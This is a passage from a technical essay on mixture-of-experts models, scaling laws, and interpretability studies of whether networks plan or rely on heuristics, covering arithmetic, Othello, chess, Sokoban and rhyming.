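Left alone, training tends to spoil this arrangement. An expert that the router happens to choose slightly more often gets more training, improves, and attracts still more tokens, until a few experts do nearly everything. Nakamura and colleagues discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) instead adds a bias to each expert's score and adjusts it after every training step:

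new bias = old bias + 0.02 × sign(1/n − the expert's share of tokens)

With eight experts, an equal share is 12.5%. If an expert receives 20% of the tokens, its bias falls by 0.02, and if it receives 5%, its bias rises by the same amount. The bias affects which experts the router chooses but not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek-V4 combines this kind of correction with a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text.

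Balancing makes it unlikely that each expert will hold exactly one skill. If skills follow the Zipf distribution used earlier, with α = 0.4, the most common one accounts for about 32% of all calls. But if 72 experts divide the work equally, each handles only 1.4%. The most common skill would then fill 23 experts, while the tenth most common skill and every rarer one would each fill less than one. DeepSeek's design partly reduces this mismatch with *shared experts*, which process every token and can hold whatever nearly all tokens need.

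### Counting the mixtures

Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and DeepSeek trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters and 72 routed experts per layer (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). Each token uses six of the experts in a layer, and there are 156,238,908 ways to choose those six. If the choice in each of the model's 30 layers were independent, a token could take about 10²⁴⁶ different routes. Other models have more experts per layer. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2.

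The router needs very little computation to choose one set of experts out of 156 million, a choice that takes 27 bits to specify. Each token's vector has 2,560 numbers, so a router for 72 experts needs 184,320 weights. The routers in all 30 layers have about 5.5 million weights, or 0.02% of the model. The router saves computation by scoring each expert separately instead of comparing whole sets, which works well only if an expert's usefulness doesn't depend much on which others are picked. It ranks experts by how well each matches the token, without predicting what would happen if the layer used them, so it is more like a heuristic than a search.

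Splitting experts into smaller ones greatly increases the number of possible combinations. With 16 experts and two used per token, there are 120 possible pairs. If developers split each expert into four and use eight of the resulting 64 per token, the layer has the same number of expert weights and does about the same amount of computation, but the number of possible sets rises to 4.4 billion. DeepSeekMoE, the 2024 design that DeepSeek still uses, splits its experts this way.

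The number of possible expert sets is a poor guide to what a model can do, because two sets that differ by one expert may have almost the same effect. Cheng and colleagues also trained a version with 55 experts per layer instead of 72, which cut the number of possible sets to 29 million, less than a fifth of the original number. That version did better on nearly every test because they used the freed parameters for a lookup table.

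The rule for choosing experts can also be simple. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula assigns experts based only on the token's identity. If "bank" is a single token, those layers process it with the same experts whether the text is about a river or a loan.

### What experts specialize in

Early studies disagreed about what the experts learn, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026). Some, including the papers that introduced DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, reported that experts specialize in broad domains such as biology or coding. Others, including the paper on Mixtral, found that experts responded mainly to particular tokens or to syntax.

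Herbst and colleagues think both descriptions miss the right level of detail. They had one language model describe what an expert does, based on text where the expert was highly active, and another test the description on new examples. They measured activity by how much the expert added to the layer's output, because the router can select an expert that then contributes almost nothing. They did this for hundreds of experts and concluded that many have a narrow job. One expert, for instance, closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. This is close to what this debate means by a skill, because the expert performs a specific operation within one domain rather than representing the whole domain.

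They also compared individual neurons in 12 models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they tried to predict whether a token was an example of it from the activity of a few neurons. In mixtures of experts, a single neuron was often almost enough, while dense models usually needed several. The difference was largest in models that use a small fraction of their experts. However, the researchers tested every expert in every layer and kept the best result, so the mixtures had many more chances to produce a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

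Specialization by language varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared the average weight that routers gave each expert on Hebrew and on English text, and counted a difference of more than 0.1 on a relative scale as a preference. By this measure, 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model preferred one language, but only about a quarter of those in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models did. This measure may hide some specialization because it averages same-numbered experts across layers, even though they have no particular connection. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) instead counts how often the router picks each expert, and treats an expert as exclusive to a language if that language dominates its use. The number of exclusive experts therefore depends on the threshold for dominance.

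Experts may also be the wrong unit to measure. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked for domain specialization in single neurons and found no clear boundaries between experts. Neurons that mattered for one domain clustered in a few experts, but many of them mattered for other domains too. During pretraining, the importance of individual neurons shifted considerably within experts while expert-level statistics stayed stable, so tracking only the routing would have missed the change.

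These findings are compatible if the router sends each expert loosely related material. A bracket-closing expert may hold several small skills, and one skill may be spread over several experts, so we can't infer the number of skills in a model's library from its number of experts. Separating skills more cleanly might need a different training method. *EMO* (2026), for example, compares two models with identical architectures, one of them trained with an objective intended to make its experts more modular.

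### How loss changes with more experts

Developers can enlarge the library by adding experts without increasing the computation per token. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained many models, varying library size and computation per token separately. They define *sparsity* as the share of experts that a token does not use, so the model with six active experts out of 72 has a sparsity of 92%.

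Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter per training token. With a budget of 10²⁰ operations, a model with a billion active parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens, and one with half as many can train on 33 billion. Abnar and colleagues found that under a fixed budget, the best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense models but fewer active parameters. The sparse models therefore trained on more text, and their loss was lower. At every budget tested, loss kept falling as sparsity increased.

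This changes if memory limits the total number of parameters. A small model that is too sparse has too little computation for each token, so its loss is lowest at some intermediate sparsity. The larger the model is for its training budget, the higher the best sparsity. Abnar and colleagues summarized their results in one formula:

loss = a/parameters^p + b/tokens^q + c/share^r + d/(share^u × parameters^v) + e

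Here "share" is the fraction of experts in use, and the letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms also appear in scaling laws for dense models. The fitted value of r is negative, so the third term shrinks as the share gets smaller. The fourth term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. The fit excluded models with 98% sparsity, which were used to check its predictions.

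Later work confirms the main pattern. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to new training runs, and sparser models again had a lower loss at every budget. But as its title indicates, the model that makes the best use of arithmetic operations is not necessarily the best one to train on real hardware, because all the experts have to be held in memory and chips have to send tokens to one another. Abnar and colleagues did not account for either requirement.

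The size of the experts matters as well as their number. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) measures how many times more computation a dense model would need to match a mixture of experts. This multiple depended most on the share of parameters that are active, and less on how finely the experts are divided. The paper predicts that the multiple would exceed seven with a budget of 10²² operations, 3.1% of parameters active and fairly small experts, and finds that it grows with the budget. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and not its exponents, so extra experts would lower the curve without making it much steeper.

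A mixture-of-experts model can store far more than it uses at any moment, as the toy model with shared skills assumed, and the extra storage lowers its average loss. This result is important for the debate about reuse, but the average loss doesn't show whether the extra experts hold new skills or facts.

### Recall and reasoning

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested these two possibilities separately. For recall, they trained models to memorize a phone book of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, then recorded the largest book for which each model got at least 90% of the numbers right. A mixture of experts could memorize about as much as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, even when each token used only two of 64 experts. A mixture with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many parameters.

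To test reasoning, the researchers gave models a list of the links in a network of 50 points and asked for the shortest path between two of the points. Adding experts did little to improve accuracy. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters, which the researchers increased by making the vectors wider.

They also proved results that help explain the contrast. Suppose a model has to memorize arbitrary labels for a million inputs, each made up of vectors of 100 numbers. A router can divide the inputs among 100 experts, leaving each with about 10,000 labels to store. The router needs 100 × 100, or 10,000, weights. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the model has about 20,000 active parameters, while a dense model would need about a million.

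Dividing the work among experts doesn't help with certain questions about graphs, such as whether two points are connected through exactly one other point. The experts get their input from the part of the layer that combines information from different tokens, and if the vectors there are too narrow, some of the necessary information never reaches the experts. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer model below a certain width can't solve this problem, however many experts it has. A dense model with the same total number of parameters can be wide enough to solve it. The proof doesn't rule out a solution by a deeper model or one that writes out intermediate steps.

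Language models followed the same pattern. After training on about 65 billion tokens, mixtures of experts roughly matched dense models of the same total size on questions about the world, but did worse on common-sense and mathematical reasoning. The larger mixtures also had a bigger performance gap between math problems from the training data and new problems, which suggests that they had memorized more of the answers.

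Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts can worsen performance on some tasks. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them from mathematical text. More experts always reduced the training loss and improved performance on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved up to a point and then got worse. It was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for this amount of text. Models trained mainly on Python code showed a similar decline on programming problems when they had many active parameters.

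One explanation Nakamura and colleagues offer is that the experts have to divide the training data. If each token goes to two experts, each expert trains on about 31 billion tokens when there are eight experts, but only about 1 billion when there are 256. This is the toy model's division by N, with tuning spread over experts instead of tasks. It would matter less if the experts shared weights, but each has its own. They note that with more training data, the best number of experts for reasoning might be higher.

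The models with too many experts remained behind even after the researchers trained all the models further on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They also remained behind in a separate test, where the researchers let each model answer every question 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods did raise accuracy. Abnar and colleagues found that written reasoning helped mixtures of experts more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The two results are compatible because the first compares mixtures with each other and the second compares them with dense models.

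There is evidence that experts are useful for more than recall. Jelassi and colleagues compared mixtures with dense models of the same total size, which puts mixtures at a disadvantage because the dense models do far more computation per token. When they compared models with the same loss on new text, the mixtures were better at recall and about equal at reasoning. Cheng and colleagues provide stronger evidence, from models that all used 3.8 billion active parameters and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

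| Test (score in %) | Dense, 4.1 billion parameters | 72 experts, 26.7 billion | 55 experts and lookup table, 26.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

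Replacing the dense network with 72 experts raised the score on GSM8K by 23 percentage points, more than the 16 points gained on TriviaQA, and nearly doubled the score on MATH. The model was trained on only about ten tokens per parameter, half of what Nakamura and colleagues found best for reasoning, so a version with fewer experts might have done even better at mathematics. Experts therefore improve both recall and reasoning when computation is held constant, but they help recall much more than reasoning when total size is held constant.

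### A lookup table beside the experts

If experts serve partly as storage for facts, a simpler kind of storage might do that job with less computation. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a module called Engram, which they describe as *conditional memory*. At each position in a text, Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last two and the last three tokens into addresses in a very large table, then fetches the vectors stored there. The text alone determines the addresses, so the model doesn't have to choose among entries. A learned gate then compares the fetched vectors with the context and reduces their influence if they don't fit.

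Cheng and colleagues kept the total size and the computation per token fixed and varied how much of the unused capacity went to the table instead of to experts. Giving the table 20–25% worked best, lowering the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109 in a model with about 10 billion parameters. When the table took about 60%, the loss was roughly the same as with no table, although the smaller of their two test models then had only 46 experts instead of 106. A table that does no reasoning could therefore replace more than half of the experts without raising the loss much. But performance got worse when the table took nearly all of the unused capacity, because a fixed entry can't adapt to the context.

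Surprisingly, the phrase table helped more on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, than on tests of factual recall. In the larger models in the table above, it raised the score on BBH by 5 percentage points, on TriviaQA by 1.9 and on PopQA by only 0.2. Cheng and colleagues think the phrase table frees the early layers for other work. An ordinary language model takes about six layers to combine the words in "Diana, Princess of Wales" and recognize the name, but a lookup can supply the result at once. Consistent with this, the internal representations in layer 5 of the model with a phrase table were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without one. A larger library of fixed entries can thus leave more room for computation at run time.

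Switching the table off after training reduced the model's performance on TriviaQA to 29% of its normal level, but performance on one reading comprehension test fell only to 93%. The model had never trained without its table, so the experiment exaggerates how much factual recall depends on having one. The version with only experts scored almost as well on TriviaQA as the version with the table, so experts can store most of the same facts.

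The table could also grow very large with little slowdown. Loss fell as a power law as the number of entries rose from about 260,000 to 10 million, with no extra computation. In another test, a table with 100 billion parameters, kept in a computer's ordinary memory, slowed text generation by no more than 2.8%. The computer can work out the addresses in advance and fetch the entries while earlier layers are still running. Because phrases follow a Zipf distribution, it could also keep the common ones in fast memory and the long tail in slower storage. This makes it practical to store many rare items, but it doesn't make them reusable, since an entry is useful only when nearly the same words appear again.

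### Which mechanisms have to work together

A sparse model saves computation only if each token needs just a small part of it. In the January 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud suggested that the limit of such models depends on which mechanisms they need at the same time.

Suppose a layer has 72 mechanisms, one in each expert, and can use six experts per token. It can use any combination of up to six mechanisms, but a prediction that needs ten is possible only if training has put mechanisms that often work together into the same expert. If the same ten mechanisms always handle LaTeX, for example, two larger experts with five each would be enough.

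Grouping helps less when a mechanism has many different partners. Keeping track of open brackets, for example, is useful in LaTeX, Python and ordinary prose. The model could store a copy of this mechanism in each group, but that wastes space. It could put the mechanism in a shared expert that processes every token, but that adds work on tokens that don't need it. Or it could use one of its six places for the mechanism each time. Even when skills recombine too freely for grouping to help much, the computation per token needs to grow only with the number of skills a prediction uses at once, not with the size of the library, so using three skills out of 10,000 takes no more active experts than using three out of 100.

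A model that writes out its reasoning can also use different mechanisms at different tokens, so a task that needs ten skills may never need all ten at the same token. This could be one reason Abnar and colleagues saw a larger benefit from written reasoning in mixtures of experts.

The model could still be searching internally. An expert is a small network, and it could carry out one step of a search, such as scoring a next line that other experts had proposed for a proof. Routing statistics would not reveal this, because an expert that closes brackets and one that compares ways of continuing a formula could both look like LaTeX specialists.

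Hobbhahn and others' argument about space applies to standard mixtures of experts, because each layer has its own experts. *Tying the Loop* proposes sharing experts across several layers, mainly to save memory. In such a model, one copy of a search step could serve all the layers that share it.

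## What has been found inside trained networks

Routing statistics can't show whether a network is searching or applying fixed rules, so researchers have to examine the computation itself. They have done this for arithmetic, board games, puzzles and short poems.

### Probes and causal tests

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. If a probe can predict the move a chess network will make after its next one, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a probe that seems to detect how safe the king is but may be detecting the number of pieces on the board. A probe can also compute the information itself instead of reading it from the activations, so researchers usually train another probe on the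 raw input or on an untrained network for comparison.

A causal test changes a network's activations and measures the effect on the output. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copy one activation from one run into the other, and let the computation continue. If the answer changes, the network relied on something in that activation. In *ablation*, they set an activation to zero or its average value.

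In causal tests, changing one concept often disturbs others, and a negative result rules out only the form of search the researchers looked for. A chess network might, for example, search over threats it has to deal with and never represent candidate moves in a form that a simple probe can read. Failing to find search is therefore fairly weak evidence that a network doesn't search.

### Arithmetic

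Arithmetic should be a favorable case for the compression argument, because the method of column addition is far shorter than a list of sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four open language models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the later layers produce the answer.

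In Llama 3 8B, the model they examined most closely, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough for each type of calculation. Most of them respond to a simple pattern. For instance, one is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly increases support for matching answers, and the correct answer usually ends up with the most. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to heuristics of this kind.

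They then ablated the neurons whose heuristics matched a particular problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't match. Ablating only one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on matching problems by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, so the model seldom depended on a single rule.

A larger library of heuristics might not have fixed Llama 3 8B's mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons, on average, than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support.

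Nikankin and colleagues point out that people defined the categories of heuristics, and that the models read a number such as 226 as a single token. Column addition requires separate digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might learn a different method. The study also tested only immediate answers, whereas a reasoning model can write out the column addition before answering.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the sum ends in 5. Together they produce 95. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, but looking them up helps with all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Korf's table for the Rubik's Cube gives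 the same saving, on a problem that also splits into parts.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. A model's own explanation is therefore poor evidence about whether it used an algorithm or a set of heuristics. Text that a reasoning model writes before its answer is different because it can affect the answer, but it may still leave out much of the computation.

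### Othello

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that receives a list of moves in the board game Othello and predicts which moves are legal next. To do this well, it has to work out who holds each square. The interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) presents evidence that it works this out with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The evidence does not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

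A follow-up post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes rules that each check for a line of a certain number of one player's discs, in a certain direction, ending at a disc of the other player. These are the lines that a new disc can capture. Othello has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions, but only about a thousand rules of this form fit on the board, so here too a modest library covers an enormous number of cases.

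A reader commenting on the interim report thought these rules might be close to the best solution for a transformer. A programmer would write the capture rule once and loop over the board. A transformer can't loop within a single pass, so a general rule might take up at least as much space as a separate copy for each position.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the Othello experiments to seven language models and found that the models learned very similar representations of the board. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network, but each model could still be computing the board with either local rules or an algorithm.

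The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* generalizes from work of this kind. It proposes that networks consist of simple functions learned from data, and that scaling mostly adds more of them and more ways to combine them. The essay concedes that any computation fits this description if the number of heuristics is unlimited. It also warns that researchers will tend to find more simple heuristics than complex structures because simple heuristics are easier to find. The essay allows that networks may search, but search would itself consist of heuristics on this account, so the hypothesis is compatible with much of the evidence for planning.

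### Look-ahead in a chess network

Playing chess well seems to require thinking ahead. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a tree search, but researchers can study the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. In one pass, it gives every legal move a probability.

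Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, selected about 22,500 puzzles that the Leela network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle had one winning move. They made a small change to each position that strongly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original one, one square at a time.

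In the middle layers, one of the most important squares was the one where the player's following move would end, two half-moves later. On average, patching this square in layer 10 would reduce a 50% probability for the correct move to 13%. Patching the most influential uninvolved square would reduce it only to about 37%. An attention head in layer 12 passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero would cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe could read the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

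These results show look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues did not call it search because they followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. They also chose difficult tactical positions, and Leela may handle ordinary ones with heuristics.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used 609 puzzles, each with two good lines of play, to test whether the chess network Leela compares alternatives. Leela gave the two first moves roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. The expected continuation of each option therefore seems to influence the choice, which comes close to a search with two candidates.

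Cruz also traced look-ahead as far as the seventh half-move, although the signal there was faint. The attention head in layer 12 helped with moves at several distances, so Leela reuses some of the same components when it looks further ahead. But the head's importance depended on which squares the moves shared and on whether the line ended in checkmate. A uniform search procedure would be less likely to treat these cases differently. Cruz could not determine whether Leela was planning or matching sophisticated patterns, and a library of tactical patterns several moves long could explain much of the evidence.

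### When a heuristic overrules look-ahead

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, replicated the look-ahead tests and then examined how the move Leela favours changes from layer to layer. They passed the activations from each layer directly to the part of the network that chooses a move, which shows what Leela would play if the later layers did nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles had solutions ending in checkmate.

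The look-ahead mechanism worked much as usual in these cases. A probe could still decode the player's following move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles Leela solved. But the last layers increasingly favoured safe play, and Leela chose a quiet move in 68% of the puzzles.

To test whether caution was the cause, the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new successes and 129 new failures.

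Leela's network is trained to match the results of a tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the lost puzzles, an average of 93% of the search effort went to the correct move, so the training objective did not cause the failures. Caution is probably a good rule in most games, and training contains few positions where the best move is a surprising sacrifice. A general heuristic can therefore fail on rare cases even when the network has computed the right answer by other means.

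Hobbhahn and others described a mixture in which heuristics generate options and search chooses among them. In Leela, however, look-ahead can find a move that a heuristic then rules out, so finding a search process inside a network would not be enough to predict the network's behaviour. The researchers ran the causal tests on only one Leela network and did not work out exactly how it implements its preference for safety.

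### Strong chess from a single pass

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, is the best-known result on chess without an outer search, but it does not establish how the network chooses its moves internally. The network learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that searches, so *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

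Much of the search therefore happened before the network played any games, as the toy model predicts for a network that relies on heuristics. But Jenner and colleagues note that the network resembles Leela in design and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too.

Sandmann and colleagues see a parallel with reasoning models, which explore possible chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful chains more likely, so run-time search can supply training data for faster responses later, as trial and error did for the child with the logic puzzles.

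### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned to play on 8×8 boards with four boxes. Its designers hadn't given it a model of the game's rules or a planning procedure. Its recurrent network applies the same weights three times before each action.

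They counted the agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. The smallest probes had 160 parameters, but they did far better than probes that received the raw board. Together, the predictions for individual squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

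The researchers could then watch the plans develop. In one case, the agent began with an obvious route, found that it was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. The agent built its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Changing a plan inside the network changed what the agent did, so the plans helped cause its behavior. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation.

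This is the clearest match in these studies to the definition of search as generating candidates and picking one, although the agent builds and repairs routes piece by piece instead of listing complete solutions. It also fits Vendrov's concession that recurrent networks can reuse one search procedure efficiently.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan inside the network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan improved over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gave it more time to compute before it had to push a box. The researchers also extended the network to levels much larger than those it was trained on.

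*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how such a network builds its plans. Certain activations record which way a box will move if it reaches a given square. Small learned filters extend these paths from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and negative values mark obstacles.

Each filter is a simple rule that the network applies all over the board and on every pass. One could call the filters a small library of heuristics, and together they carry out something like a two-way search. So finding simple rules in single neurons or filters doesn't rule out search in the network as a whole.

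### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They built a simplified copy of the model whose parts are easier to interpret, used it to form hypotheses about how the model reaches its output, and tested those hypotheses on the real model.

In one poem, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated the features for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

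The model therefore selects a rhyming word in advance and writes the line towards it. It also represents more than one candidate word, but the experiment doesn't show that it works out a line for each and compares them. A stored association between sounds and rhyming words could supply the candidates. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

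Reasoning models can also plan in the text they write. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised routes with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that sometimes corrects its approach after a mistake. These corrections appear in the text, so no probe is needed to see them. They show that the model can revise a plan as it writes, but not whether the network also compares alternatives internally before it writes each token.

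### Circuits that serve several tasks

The case for reuse also requires that the same parts of a network help with different tasks. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature that adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also helps outside arithmetic problems, for example in predicting the end time of an astronomical measurement or the year of a journal article. In one citation, adding the volume number, 36, to the relevant starting year, 1959, gave 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

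The model can also combine stored facts in a single pass. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates features for Texas and then uses them to find Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the step from a state to its capital evidently works for more than one state. A direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed to the original answer, which means the model used both a reusable method and a shortcut.

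Some features also work across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language, though this required an intervention at six times the features' normal activation. The model also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, as one would expect if reuse increases with scale.

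Reuse is only partial, however. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* similarly predicted that a general language model would use different circuits for chess and Go, even though the same search algorithm can play both. The Leela and Sokoban results can't test this, because each of those networks plays only one game.

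The shared circuits also don't explain how a model selects them. To predict the year of a journal article, the model has to recognize that it should add and work out which numbers to use. Lindsey and colleagues found features that steer a result towards the final answer or towards a further step, but they left the wider question of how the model recognizes hidden addition problems for future work. The evidence for shared skills is therefore stronger than the evidence about what selecting them requires.

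### Did greater diversity change the mechanism?

If Hubinger and colleagues are right, training the same network on more diverse tasks will make it rely more on search. None of these studies of heuristics, look-ahead and planning tested this by varying only the diversity of the training tasks.

The closest evidence comes from the earlier experiments on in-context learning, where greater task diversity led networks to adopt a general method, though that method was not necessarily search.

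Nikankin and colleagues compared versions of Pythia from different stages of training. The final model's heuristics developed gradually, and at earlier stages, those that had already appeared accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. The researchers saw no sign that a different mechanism had come first. This suggests that longer training did not turn the heuristics into an algorithm, but they didn't test the effect of a wider or narrower range of problems.

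Comparing the networks doesn't answer the question either. Language models train on a far wider range of tasks than an agent that plays only Sokoban, yet the clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban agents. This counts against the prediction if N is the number of kinds of task, but fits it if N is the number of levels that need different solutions, because a single puzzle game can have a huge number of those. The Sokoban networks are also recurrent, had a different training objective, and play a game in which careless moves can't be undone. Any of these differences could have favoured planning.

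## Which scaling measurements would tell the two pictures apart

Inspecting a network's computation is slow, and the clearest results so far come from small networks and single games. Researchers can also vary a model's size, training tasks or run-time computation and measure how its performance changes. These measurements help only where a library of heuristics and a search would produce different results.

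### What each kind of model would do

There are three possibilities to compare: a library with a separate entry for each task, as in the original toy model; a library whose tasks share skills; and search.

Suppose developers increase the number of tasks a thousandfold and want to keep the same accuracy. A library with a separate entry for each task needs a thousand times as many parameters. If each task combines three shared skills, ten times as many skills can be enough. If the new tasks only recombine old skills, the library doesn't have to grow. A search procedure doesn't have to grow either, if Hubinger and colleagues are right that the difficulty of building one hardly depends on the number of tasks.

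Accuracy on rare tasks also distinguishes the three. If a system stores a separate entry for each task, its accuracy is high on common tasks and near chance on those too rare to have an entry. If it combines shared skills, a rare task is easy when its parts are common. If it searches, its accuracy depends on how many options it has to consider, regardless of how common the task is.

A library with a separate entry for each combination of skills can't handle combinations it hasn't seen. If it reuses skills across combinations, errors accumulate, so 95% accuracy per skill gives about 60% accuracy on ten skills in a row. A searcher that can check its results can try again after a mistake. With 100 skills and no feedback before the end, a million tries cover every sequence of three skills but only 1% of the sequences of four. The searcher's accuracy should drop sharply at four skills, and allowing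 more tries should move the drop to longer sequences.

| Measurement | Separate entries | Shared skills | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters needed as N grows, at fixed accuracy | Rise in proportion to N | Rise with the number of skills, which can be as slow as N^(1/d) | Stay about the same |
| Accuracy on rarer tasks | Falls to chance beyond some rank | Falls if the task needs a rare skill | Depends on the number of options, not on frequency |
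| Accuracy on unseen combinations as d grows | At chance for every d | Declines gradually | Holds up until the options outnumber the tries |
| Gain from run-time computation on unfamiliar tasks | None | Stops once the model can write out every step | Continues as the model tries more candidates |
| Gain from adding experts | Continues as long as entries are missing | Shrinks once the model has the common skills | Small |

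A real model may store some answers, combine skills for other tasks and search for answers to the rest, so these predictions apply to one group of tasks at a time. For example, adding experts without increasing the computation per token can keep improving recall after reasoning has stopped improving.

Parameter counts could rule out a library with a separate entry for each kind of task, but they hardly distinguish a library of shared skills from search, because neither needs many extra parameters. It is more informative to measure whether extra run-time computation helps on tasks that require a skill the model never learned. The extra computation can't retrieve a skill missing from the library, but it may let a model that searches work out a solution from more basic steps.

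### Why total loss can't decide

Total loss averages over all these tasks, which hides the differences between them. In the January 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud considers a network that never learns one skill in every r, however large it gets. Under the Zipf distribution that Michaud and colleagues assumed, the missing skills have ranks r, 2r, 3r and so on, and their frequencies add up to

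missing share of demand = r^(−(α+1))

If every tenth skill is missing and α is 0.4, the missing skills account for about 4% of demand. The loss on predictions that need them never improves, so the average loss levels off at a higher value. But the network still learns the other skills in order of frequency, and the loss above that value falls as parameters^(−α), just as it would if no skills were missing.

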